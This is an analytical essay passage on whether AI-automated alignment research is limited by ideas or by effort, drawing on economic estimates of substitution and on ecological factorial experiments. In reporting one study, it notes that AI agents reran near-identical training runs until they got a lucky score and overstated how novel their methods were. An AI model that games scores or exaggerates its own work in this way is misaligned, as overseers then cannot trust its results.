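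The later agents used a newer version of Claude, so they may also have been better at changing course. On two of the failures, they switched to a different type of training once it started to score higher. Wen and colleagues compared only one team with directions to one without, so chance may have affected their result. A more informative experiment would give vague directions to some agents and none to others, and test both groups with and without a survey of the literature.

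### Matching a published idea

The research group Epoch AI set agents a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The agents had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper describing that method, had no internet access, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a lucky score, and both exaggerated how new their methods were.

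The agents in this test had a score to optimise, so a score alone isn't enough for effort to produce good ideas. They also had plenty of computing time. Training all 1,601 methods in the study by Chen and colleagues would have taken only about 800 GPU-hours, at half an hour each.

One important difference is that Wen and colleagues' agents competed with methods that worked poorly, while Epoch AI's agents competed with a method that people had published because it worked well. Suppose the human method was the best of 1,000 attempts by researchers around the world. An agent that made 100 attempts of the same general quality would have only about a 9% chance of beating it, and a good human researcher might well fail the same test.

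Owen and Bye also tested agents that already had the idea. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had recent enough training data that both seemed to have memorised the paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate test, Fable 5 received the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original result, so a shortage of ideas was evidently not the only problem, and carrying out the idea well was difficult too.

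### Research without a score

Both kinds of difficulty appear in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), in which the agents had no score to optimise. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model's input data have changed in character. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model fees, and computing time for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

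The agents did all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their initial hypotheses were also good, and resembled the original authors' first approaches. But they tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and when early results were disappointing, they gave these hypotheses up within ten hours and settled for weaker ones. David Africa, who graded one of the papers, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

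Effort was not the binding constraint. One of the two agents planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, and both left more than half of their budget for model fees unspent, although an AI reviewer had rejected every draft. They responded to the criticism by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues think that more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults.

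Making the agent keep going didn't solve the problem either. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests using GPT-5.6 Sol, with a set-up that restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. The agent used up the $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes. Trial runs without extended reasoning produced worse papers, so more thinking at each step did seem to help.

The agents lacked ideas in the middle of the project, such as a stronger test of the same hypothesis, a different way to frame the question, or the decision to start again. Counting ideas at the start would have missed this shortage. Much of the work of carrying out a research idea is coming up with smaller ones, so the shortage also makes the line between ideas and effort less clear.

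The evidence is limited to two papers. The reviewers knew that AI agents had written what they were grading, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace. But the papers had faults that didn't depend on the reviewers' views. Both exceeded the conference's page limit, and the AI reviewers had found many of the same weaknesses in the research.

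### Where more tries help

The clearest successes so far come from problems where a computer can score each attempt, attempts require few resources, and existing methods leave a lot of room for improvement. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because it has a single objective measure of success, and warned that most alignment problems are much less neat. On problems of this kind, effort can produce ideas, so more agent-hours can largely make up for a shortage of them.

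Even on these problems, some ideas may be easier to reach by searching than others. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that improved a piece of code used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The new version was more than 15% better than the best human versions. The engineers who set the task said its strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". People have made some deeper improvements in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One is Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model during training, which cut the training time by 21% in October 2024. This comparison is a little unfair to AI systems, since those of 2024 were much worse at research than the agents in these experiments.

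Africa reports the view that trying many things can partly replace intuition in machine-learning experiments, but that theoretical computer science will be slower to automate. In that field, it is hard to check whether somebody has turned a problem into the right abstraction. The formulas for the best of *K* tries assume that people can recognise the best one. If they can't tell good ideas from bad ones at all, choosing from 1,000 ideas is no better than taking the first.

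Most judgement lies somewhere in between. Si and colleagues found that experts' ratings of an idea before somebody tried it were mostly weakly correlated with ratings afterwards. Suppose that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and that the correlation between a judge's ratings and true quality is 0.2. The idea that this judge rates highest out of 1,000 will on average be 0.65 standard deviations better than a typical idea. A perfect judge choosing from only three ideas would gain 0.85 standard deviations on average. Giving the poor judge a million ideas would raise the gain from 0.65 to 0.97, while keeping 1,000 ideas and improving the correlation to 0.4 would raise it to 1.3.

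## How far one research input can replace another

In the last example, having a somewhat better judge of ideas helped more than having a thousand times as many ideas. In general, how well one input can replace another depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Nobody seems to have estimated σ for ideas and effort, in alignment research or any other field. The existing estimates are for computing power and researchers in AI research as a whole, which is mostly about making AI systems more capable.

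Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that people often divide AI's weaknesses as a researcher into having ideas and carrying them out, but that it is still unclear how to describe those weaknesses. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needed an estimate of how well AI labour replaces human researchers across research tasks and found that none exists.

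Economists who need a value for σ therefore usually assume one. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sets σ at 1 between researchers and computing power, but at 0 between research tasks. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) treat computing power for experiments as the only input, because this is plausible and keeps the model simple.

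The choice of σ matters a lot. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines how much faster AI research could go with unlimited AI researchers but no extra computing power. If the two inputs have equal weight, progress can become at most twice as fast at σ = 0.5, about 6 times as fast at 0.71, 32 times at 0.83, and 1,000 times at 0.91. An error of 0.1 in σ can therefore change the answer by a factor of 30.

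### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the purchases of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company buys the mix of staff and computing power that gets its research done most cheaply. In that case

ln(*K*/*H*) = σ × ln(*w*/*r*) + a constant,

where *K* is computing power for research, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of computing power. So σ is the slope of a line that relates what companies bought to the prices they faced. It is 2, for example, if a tenfold fall in the price of computing power relative to wages leads a company to use 100 times as much of it per employee.

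Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it. This gave an estimated σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). On this estimate, researchers and computing power would be good substitutes, perhaps because thinking more about which experiments to run can greatly reduce the number needed.

But raw computing power may be the wrong input to measure. If researchers can learn little about large models from small ones, they need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, and these get more expensive as the models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore reran the analysis with the number of these "frontier experiments" as the input, and estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would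 make researchers and frontier experiments strict complements.

Chance doesn't explain the difference. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for errors in their data, the standard errors rose to 0.66 and 0.42, but the 95% ranges still don't overlap. They are roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for computing power and −0.9 to 0.7 for frontier experiments.

The same purchases can support both answers, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the price of computing power falls by 90% while wages stay the same. Over the same period, the computing power needed to train the largest models grows 100-fold, and so does a company's computing power for research per employee.

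| Input | Change in price relative to wages | Change in quantity per employee | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | falls to a tenth | 100 times as much | 2 |
| Frontier experiments | rises tenfold | none | 0 |

Computing power got cheaper, and the company bought far more of it. But when the same input is counted in frontier experiments, it got ten times as expensive, and the company still bought the same number per employee, as it would if it couldn't do without them.

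Whitfill and Wu have better data for the version with computing power. But if that version were right, the estimate shouldn't have changed when they allowed for the size of the largest models, and it changed completely. This is a reason to lean towards complements, though not a strong one, since both versions could be wrong.

How far one input can replace another therefore depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. The evidence from alignment research is mixed. Chen and colleagues selected methods after tests on a small model, and those methods still worked on larger ones, but the method that Wen and colleagues tried on a production model gained only half a point.

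### Objections to the data

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year, so they checked how much the estimates depended on their choices. The table gives σ with its standard error in brackets.

| Sample or method | σ with computing power | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
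| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages to correct for bias | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That seems fair for frontier experiments, but less so for computing power. There, a different way of calculating prices brings σ below 1, which makes the inputs complements, and the estimate from 2020 onwards is too uncertain to show whether σ is above or below 1.

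The figures for research computing are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu started with estimates of the computing power each company used to train its models, and assumed that research always used a third as much, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI instead estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development that year, and only about 10% of it on the final training runs of models it released. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI doesn't count the trial runs before a final run as training.

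One critic calculated that the paper's method implied about $30 million of research computing at OpenAI in 2024, but the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill and Wu replied that such an error needn't affect σ. If the true amount is always 30 times the measured one, every point on the graph moves up by the same distance and the slope stays the same. They agreed that the gap should make people less confident in the results. Their argument fails if the error changed over time, because computing prices were falling over the same period and the changing error would therefore alter the slope.

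The fixed ratio is a bigger problem for the other estimate. If research always uses a third as much computing power as training, the number of frontier experiments a company can run never changes in the data. That makes it hard to learn how companies trade these experiments against other inputs, and the paper acknowledges that this estimate could be badly wrong.

A second critic doubted that the companies buy the cheapest mix. The critic guessed that a 1% increase in researchers would help Anthropic about 2.5 times as much as a 1% increase in computing power. Yet Anthropic spends only about 0.28 times as much on researchers as on computing power. At σ = 1 these ratios should be equal, but they differ by a factor of nine. The reply cited reports that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing in 2024, a ratio of 0.7, which would reduce the gap to less than a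 factor of four. But the reply also acknowledged that the cost of hiring very fast, or discounts for buying chips in bulk, could bias σ.

A third objection was that better algorithms let a company do more with the same chips, so the effective price of computing power has fallen faster than rental prices have. Whitfill and Wu accepted this too. If algorithms improved as fast as computing power got cheaper relative to wages, the estimate of 2.58 would drop to about 1.8. The estimate for frontier experiments wouldn't change, because better algorithms reduce the cost of the experiments and the final training run by the same proportion.

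Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive, which is probably right. The two estimates show how to ask the question and how much the answer depends on the unit, but they give little reason to prefer any particular σ, even for AI research.

### Inputs that grow a millionfold

It may also be wrong to look for a single σ. Between 2012 and 2025, the computing power available for AI experiments grew roughly 100-million-fold, while research labour grew perhaps a few thousand-fold. Suppose σ was 0.71 throughout. If the two inputs mattered equally in 2012, computing power would now be so plentiful that doubling it would add only about 1% to progress. If they matter equally now, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have added only about 1%. Both results are hard to believe, because companies now pay enormous sums for chips and extra researchers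 seem to have been useful all along.

Someone who believes σ is low can reply by counting frontier experiments again. The largest training runs have grown with the supply of computing power, so the number of frontier experiments a company can run has changed much less than its computing power. This also explains why companies keep spending so much on chips even as chips get cheaper.

Critics of this reply imagine an AI company with the same chips but staff who think ten times more slowly, the best of whom are only as good as a typical employee today. It would probably make much slower progress than the real companies. But if going from slow staff to today's staff speeds up progress a lot, it would be a strange coincidence if the benefit stopped exactly at today's level. Defenders respond that today's researchers say they need more computing power, whereas the slow staff wouldn't have time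 to use what they had. But even slow staff could let computers search through many designs automatically, so extra chips might still be useful to them.

One critic proposed a lopsided model instead, in which more computing power always speeds up progress, but labour only multiplies the result by a factor that can't go above some maximum, such as ten times its present value. The critic's reasoning is that at some point nobody can design a better experiment, and the only way to learn more is to run a bigger one. The CES function can't represent this, because when σ is below 1 either input can become the bottleneck. The critic admitted that the lopsided model also has an odd implication, which is that labour eventually adds nothing if both inputs keep growing.

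Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a formula for the production function because, they argue, nobody understands well enough how people and AI systems differ to know its form. They think that for many purposes it is enough to measure how much a small increase in an input helps now, though they expect that figure to change. Suppose an AI system needs two processes that each use 1 unit of computing, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the total from 2 units to 1.1, which makes the whole system 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvement in that process could never make the system more than twice as efficient as it was originally. Someone who extrapolated from the early gains would greatly overestimate the later ones.

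Another proposal from the online debate is to put the CES function inside the law of idea production. The CES function describes what a set of inputs produces in one period, but in AI research, better algorithms accumulate and make the same chips and researchers more productive in later periods. If better software makes both experiments and AI researchers cheaper, both inputs grow, and a low σ doesn't necessarily stop progress. The pace of progress then depends on how fast the slower-growing input grows.

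### Output today and growth later

The difference between output and growth also applies to ideas and effort. Suppose an agenda starts with a balanced supply of the two. Ideas then grow by 5% a year, while AI agents increase effort by 50% a year. The table uses the CES function with equal weights.

| σ | Growth in progress, first year | Growth in progress, eleventh year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 6% |
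| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 26% | 43% |

In the first year σ hardly matters. Ideas and effort both contribute, and even someone with quite accurate measurements of progress couldn't tell the three cases apart. By the eleventh year, growth at σ = 0.5 has dropped almost to 5%, the growth rate of ideas. At σ = 2 it is moving towards 50%, the growth rate of effort.

When σ is below 1, the slower-growing input eventually sets the growth rate by itself, even though both inputs affect output at the start. That input may not be the scarcer one today. For example, an agenda could be short of effort now and still have its long-run growth set by how fast researchers find ideas.

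### Two conditions for progress that speeds itself up

Tadepalli applies this kind of reasoning to whether AI systems that do AI research could keep progress accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers and chips. Models of this usually follow the law of idea production in assuming that enough ordinary researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli finds that assumption implausible.

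Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that are poor substitutes for each other. AI can improve in capability, which is the share of these tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does on the tasks it can do with a given amount of computing power. In Tadepalli's model, better work on a task is equivalent to more work on it, so an AI system that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient.

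Suppose a company has 100 human researchers, AI can do half of the research tasks, and the company's chips can run AI labour worth 300 researchers. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, the company's total research capacity is also worth 300 researchers. The table shows how this capacity changes as AI improves.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 300 researchers | AI labour worth 3,000 | Unlimited AI labour |
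|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 387 | 400 |
| 90% | 400 | 2,703 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 400 | 3,100 | 1,000,000 |

If AI only becomes more efficient, the company moves along the top row. People still have to do the other half of the tasks, which limits capacity to 400. If AI only becomes more capable, the company moves down the first column. The same AI labour has to cover more tasks, and capacity can't exceed the total supply of labour, 100 + 300 = 400. Capacity goes far beyond 400 only if AI improves in both ways.

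In general, with *L* human researchers, AI labour *X* and a share α of tasks that AI can do, capacity can't exceed either of two ceilings:

*L* + *X* and *L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

Efficiency improvements raise the *L* + *X* ceiling, and capability improvements raise the ceiling set by human-only tasks. Tadepalli defines a return for each. The efficiency return is the number of times AI labour doubles when total research to date doubles, and the capability return is the number of times the human-only ceiling doubles. Ideas get harder to find, so each advance takes more research than the last. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research produces more than one doubling of capacity, so both returns have to be above 1.

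The smaller return limits growth in the long run because research capacity stays below both ceilings. Suppose that at each stage of progress AI labour doubles, starting at 1,000 researchers' worth, while the ceiling set by human-only tasks grows tenfold, starting at 200. At first the human-only tasks are the tighter limit. After two stages AI labour is the tighter limit, at 4,000 compared with 20,000. After five stages the figures are 32,000 and 20 million. By then, research capacity can do little more than double at each stage, even if AI becomes capable of more tasks.

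Progress can therefore have a single binding constraint in the long run. Unless the two returns happen to be equal, only the smaller one determines whether growth eventually speeds up or slows down. But in the company that starts with 300 researchers' worth of capacity, another human researcher, more efficient AI and more capable AI would each raise output now. Efficiency could therefore be the constraint on long-run growth in AI progress without being the only thing that would raise output this year.

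Growth may also take a while to approach its long-run rate. In the example with ideas and effort, when σ = 0.5, growth took about ten years to fall close to that rate. A funder who cares about the next three years should focus more on output.

### Which return is lower

To estimate the efficiency return, Tadepalli compared how fast AI becomes more efficient to run at a fixed level of performance with how fast research staff grows. A weighted average of four estimates, with half the weight on the most direct one, suggests that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The return is the ratio of the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale, which is 1.07.

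The capability return is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimated from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli's estimate of the capability return is 3.45, after excluding the part of this progress that came from extra computing power.

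| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The intervals come from 200,000 simulations that drew each uncertain figure at random from a plausible range. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of this happening, because the ranges reflect only the published evidence, which is patchy. The efficiency return was smaller than the capability return in 80% of the simulations. The results therefore suggest that efficiency is the limit on growth, but leave a reasonable chance that it is capability.

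σ turns out to matter less here than one might expect. Tadepalli had to borrow a value of 0.61 from another economic model, with a range from 0 to 0.83. But learning the true value would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, compared with 45% for the rate at which AI gets more efficient. σ affects only the capability return, and even at σ = 0 that return would be about 1.35, still above the main estimate for efficiency. This holds only if σ is below 1. If tasks could easily replace each other, the work that only people can do would no longer hold research back, and efficiency alone would decide the matter.

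Cunningham and colleagues get a somewhat less favourable result with a different method. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research about 15% more productive. Staff at Anthropic reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, while the company's models gained about 16 points. That works out at 9% a point, and the staff probably overestimated the benefit. But the figure seems to be rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists also called the calculation "very loose" and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

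The biggest gap in Tadepalli's model is computing power for experiments, the input that Whitfill and Wu studied. The model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers. If frontier experiments and researchers are strict complements, the supply of experiments would be a third ceiling. It could grow more slowly than the other two, and then neither efficiency nor capability would govern growth.

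Nobody has estimated either return for alignment research, and the order could easily be different there. METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a clear scope, so they resemble the problems on which automated alignment researchers have done best. The share of alignment work that AI can do may grow much more slowly if much of that work consists of conceptual questions whose answers nobody can score. Capability would then be the more likely limit on growth, even while cheaper agents continued to raise output on problems they can already handle.

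## How to test what limits a research agenda

Nobody has measured how ideas and effort combine in alignment research, but economists and ecologists have both had to find out which input is holding growth back. Economists who advise poor countries can rarely experiment on them, so they look for indirect signs. Ecologists can add fertiliser to some plots and not others, and compare how much grows. A whole research field is hard to experiment on, much like a country, but teams of AI agents working on the same problem can be given different inputs and compared, much like plots.

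### Growth diagnostics

In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) objected to the long lists of reforms that governments often try to work through. No government can fix everything at once, and a reform that works very well in one country may do little in another. They advised governments to start with the constraint with the highest shadow price, which they called the most binding. They didn't claim that the other constraints have a shadow price of zero, so this is a bottleneck in the looser sense of the constraint that matters most.

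The biggest obstacle isn't always the most binding constraint. *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics* (Rodrik, 2013) gives the example of a huge tax on the aircraft industry in a poor country. Removing the tax would achieve very little, because the country has hardly any aircraft industry.

To find the most binding constraint, economists work down a decision tree. They start by asking whether private investment is low because finance is expensive or because investments earn too little. If finance is expensive, the problem may be foreign lenders, low domestic saving or the country's banks. If investments earn too little, the country may lack something that makes them productive, such as roads or skilled workers. Or the investments may be productive but investors can't keep the returns, perhaps because of taxes or corruption.

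Brazil and El Salvador show why looking at how much of an input a country has isn't enough to find what limits its growth. Around 2000, both had low savings, poorly educated workforces and slow growth. But in October 2001, Brazil had the highest real lending rates of 16 Latin American countries and El Salvador had the lowest. Brazil had also borrowed about as much as foreigners would lend. El Salvador had good credit, and its banks had more money than local borrowers wanted. When Salvadorans abroad sent more money home, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment barely changed. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that a lack of savings held back Brazil, while El Salvador had too few investments worth making.

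Brazil resembles an alignment research agenda with many promising directions and too few people to pursue them, while El Salvador resembles one that could hire more people but has nothing good for them to do. Counting researchers wouldn't distinguish these agendas, just as measuring savings didn't distinguish the countries.

### Four signs of a binding constraint

Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, explained in more detail what evidence to look for. Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, lists their four signs that a constraint is binding:

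1. Its shadow price is high.
2. When it loosens or tightens, growth changes a lot.
3. People try to work around it.
4. Those who need little of the scarce input are more likely to thrive.

The first sign works better for effort than for ideas. A researcher's salary gives some indication of what an employer expects to gain from another researcher. Ideas usually have no such price, because researchers publish them for anyone to use. An idea can therefore be free even when another like it would be very valuable. The extra pay for choosing research directions rather than carrying them out might be a better guide to the value of ideas, although people who choose directions usually have other skills too.

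The second sign requires one input to change while the other stays the same. Cheap AI agents might provide such a change. If an agenda speeds up soon after its researchers get more agent-hours, effort was probably limiting it, provided the agents didn't also supply the ideas. Another check is whether extra staff start to use up the backlog of good ideas, as they should if staff were the limit. A similar test is used for nutrient limits in plants. *Signatures of nutrient limitation and co-limitation*, an analysis of 118 experiments, reports that adding one nutrient to plants can change how much of another they contain. If only nitrogen is scarce, for example, extra nitrogen should dilute the phosphorus as the plants grow.

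Looking for people who work around a shortage can also help. Wen and colleagues built automated researchers because they thought human researchers were scarce, which fits the third sign. A group that keeps holding workshops, or asks people from other fields for suggestions, may be short of ideas. But people also automate work because it has become cheap, so a workaround is stronger evidence of a shortage when it is expensive.

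Hahn's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth* quotes a passage in which Hausmann illustrates the fourth sign with animals in the Sahara. Camels thrive there and hippopotamuses don't, which suggests that water is scarce. In alignment research, Wentworth's story about Bob has the same structure. If insights are scarce, the field should fill up with work that doesn't need them. That would also happen if such work were more valuable, so it would help to know whether projects that need insights do badly even with generous funding.

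Rodrik inferred from the camels that asking successful firms about their problems can mislead, because the firms that most needed the scarce input may have closed or never started. Hahn replied that a camel would still worry about water, and suggested that what limits existing firms may differ from what prevents new ones. A survey of working alignment researchers would likewise miss people who, like Wentworth's Alice, left because they couldn't find a promising idea.

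None of the four signs is conclusive, so Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner treated them as evidence for updating a probability. Suppose an agenda has a 50% chance of being short of staff, and that 80% of agendas short of staff have a long backlog, compared with 40% of other agendas. Finding a long backlog would then raise the probability to 67%. The economist Avinash Dixit recommended that researchers estimate such figures for economies, and Hausmann and colleagues conceded that a table of them would in theory be better than their decision tree. They kept the tree because people find it easier to follow. Nobody has compiled these figures for research agendas.

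### When constraints interact

Growth diagnostics ranks constraints by their direct effects, but loosening one constraint can make another worse. Suppose tariffs protect both a country's steel and the cars that its factories make from steel. Cutting the steel tariff has a direct benefit, but it also makes car-making more profitable, and the country may already make too many cars because of the car tariff. If the added overproduction is serious enough, the cut does more harm than good. Similarly, hiring more people in research can reduce progress if nobody has time to check their results.

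Hausmann and colleagues accept this, but argue that economists can rarely work out all the interactions in advance. They add that interactions are less likely to cancel a large direct effect. This is a sensible rule when one effect is much larger than the others, but it doesn't help much when two constraints each have a small effect alone and a large one together.

Other critics have made this point too. Lippolis reports that Francisco Rodríguez asked why a government should remove one constraint completely when it could halve two. Lippolis also reports that the method's inventors themselves often recommend tackling several constraints. Aghion and Durlauf (2009) also questioned the approach in *From Growth Theory to Policy Design*. According to Lippolis, one of their objections is that it can't handle cases where the supply of an input and the demand for it are both too low.

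An agenda with few ideas and few researchers would achieve very little, yet show no sign of a shortage of either. It would have no backlog of ideas, because it has enough researchers to work on them, and no idle researchers, because it has enough ideas to keep them busy.

In *Constraints to growth*, an opinion article about development banks' use of the method, Mercer-Blackman argues that it seldom produces priorities in practice, because economists can show that almost anything constrains growth in some context. Rodrik replies that poor countries have to set priorities precisely because they have many constraints. Even if we can never be sure of the diagnosis, anyone who uses the method to recommend a reform has to state which constraint the reform would loosen and what the evidence is.

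A wrong diagnosis can also do harm. Rodrik points out that if a country is short of savings, reforms that make its businesses more attractive to investors will push interest rates even higher. Similarly, a research group short of staff could lose time sorting through hundreds of new proposals.

### Liebig's law and its test

Ecologists long assumed that only one factor limits a plant's growth at a time. This is Liebig's law of the minimum, named after the nineteenth-century chemist Justus von Liebig. It is usually pictured as a barrel with staves of different lengths, which holds water only up to the top of its shortest stave. Lengthening that stave lets the barrel hold more water until another stave becomes the shortest, while lengthening any other stave makes no difference.

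A factorial experiment can test what limits a research agenda. Ecologists, for example, give some plots nitrogen, some phosphorus, some both and some neither, then compare how much grows. Testing the nutrients separately would leave out the plots that get both.

In *Nutrient co-limitation of primary producer communities*, Harpole, Ngai and colleagues (2011) collected 641 experiments of this kind on plants and algae on land, in fresh water and in the sea. They counted a response only if growth was at least 38.5% higher than without fertiliser. They chose this figure because it gave almost the same classification as a standard significance test in the 124 experiments that reported enough data to run the test.

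| Response | Experiments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only one nutrient helped | 95 | 15% |
| The second nutrient helped only after the first | 141 | 22% |
| Only both nutrients together helped | 114 | 18% |
| Each nutrient helped alone | 65 | 10% |
| Some negative response | 95 | 15% |
| No clear response | 131 | 20% |

Harpole and colleagues count the third and fourth rows, 28% of the experiments, as true co-limitation. In 54% of all experiments, the two nutrients together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. They conclude that Liebig's law fails in at least a quarter of cases and may describe a single plant better than a whole community of species.

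The law fits the results better than this conclusion suggests. It predicts the results in the first two rows, which contain 236 of the 415 experiments that found a limit. The third row also fits if the two nutrients happened to be equally scarce, as ideas and researcher-months are at the balanced point. Including that row would bring the total to 350, or 84%. Only the fourth row clearly contradicts the law.

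Plants can put more effort into getting whichever nutrient is scarce, which tends to even out the shortages, much as a sensible manager does. This could explain such a close balance in 114 experiments, which would be surprising as a coincidence. Some of the 114 may also belong in the fourth row, because a nutrient that raised growth by 20% on its own would count as having no effect. Harpole and colleagues found that many more experiments fell into the fourth row when they lowered the threshold. The total for true co-limitation changed less, and was between about 25% and 40% for thresholds from 5% to more than 200%.

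The last two rows are also relevant to research. In 59 experiments, adding one nutrient alone reduced growth, but adding both reversed the loss. Where neither nutrient helped, something else may have been scarce, such as potassium, iron or water. Similarly, if neither more ideas nor more staff sped up an agenda, the next thing to test would be its capacity to evaluate results.

### Four cells for ideas and staff

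The same design can distinguish between the main views about research. Suppose several similar agendas each produce 10 results a year. Some get more ideas, some get more staff, some get both and some get neither. The table shows the results per year for four outcomes.

| What helps | Neither added | More ideas | More staff | Both | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only staff | 10 | 10 | 14 | 14 | Single bottleneck |
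| Staff, and then ideas | 10 | 10 | 14 | 18 | Serial limitation |
| Only both together | 10 | 10 | 10 | 18 | Balanced point |
| Each alone | 10 | 12 | 12 | 18 | Joint limitation |

In the last row, extra ideas and extra staff each add 2 results when tested separately. Someone who ran only those tests would probably expect both together to add 4, but they add 8. Extra ideas add 2 results with the original staff but 6 after more people are hired, and the same is true of extra staff after new ideas are added. Testing one input at a time therefore understates what each can add. If a funder needs at least 3 extra results to justify the cost of either input, it would reject both after separate tests, even though buying both would add 8 results, more than the 6 needed to justify their combined cost.

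This row also answers Rodríguez's question about halving two constraints. If each addition doubles an input, the figures fit a CES function with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.3 and slightly diminishing returns to scale. Under that function, increasing both inputs by half would produce about 14 results, compared with 12 from doubling either one. A funder who could afford only one doubling, and found ideas and staff equally expensive, would get more results by splitting the money. The four cells would also provide an estimate of σ for ideas and effort, which is currently missing.

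The same agenda can produce the results in either of the first two rows, depending on how much staff time is added. Suppose each idea takes 6 researcher-months, and an agenda has 10 ideas and 48 months, enough for 8 projects. With 6 more months it completes 9, and 4 extra ideas make no difference, so staff looks like the single bottleneck. With 24 more months it runs out of ideas after 10 projects, and 4 extra ideas raise the total to 12, which is serial limitation. A small addition shows only what limits the agenda now, so finding what would limit it next requires a larger one.

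One round of the experiment can't show whether the limit on an agenda alternates between ideas and effort. Just after an insight, an agenda may benefit only from more staff, and a year later only from new ideas. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment at different times to detect such a change.

They would also need far more than four agendas. If results arrive at random, an agenda that averages 10 a year will often produce 7 or 13. With figures like those in the last row, they would need about 22 agendas in each cell for the expected gain from ideas alone to be twice its standard error, but only two per cell for the gain from both inputs together. A small experiment on jointly limited agendas would therefore tend to detect a gain only from the combination, which would make joint limitation look like a balanced point.

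### Adding ideas and adding staff

Adding ideas to research without adding effort is harder than adding nitrogen to soil without adding phosphorus. The simplest way is to give a team proposals that people outside it have written and checked. The proposals have to be new to the team, and the team should be free to ignore them so that it doesn't lose time carrying out bad ideas. The other teams should get something equally long to read, so that reading time doesn't affect the comparison.

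Researchers can add research directions to an experiment, but they can't produce a new insight on demand. They could instead use a problem that has already been solved and choose people or AI systems that don't know the solution. They would explain the crucial insight to some teams and withhold it from the others. The result would show how much that insight helps at different levels of effort, but not how to find the next one.

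Adding staff causes the opposite difficulty, because new researchers bring ideas. If they use these ideas, the "more staff" cell becomes partly a "both" cell, and gains from the ideas look like gains from effort. The new staff could instead be engineers who work only from the team's existing list of ideas, or agents instructed to do the same. Even this doesn't fully separate ideas from effort, because carrying out an idea requires many smaller ones.

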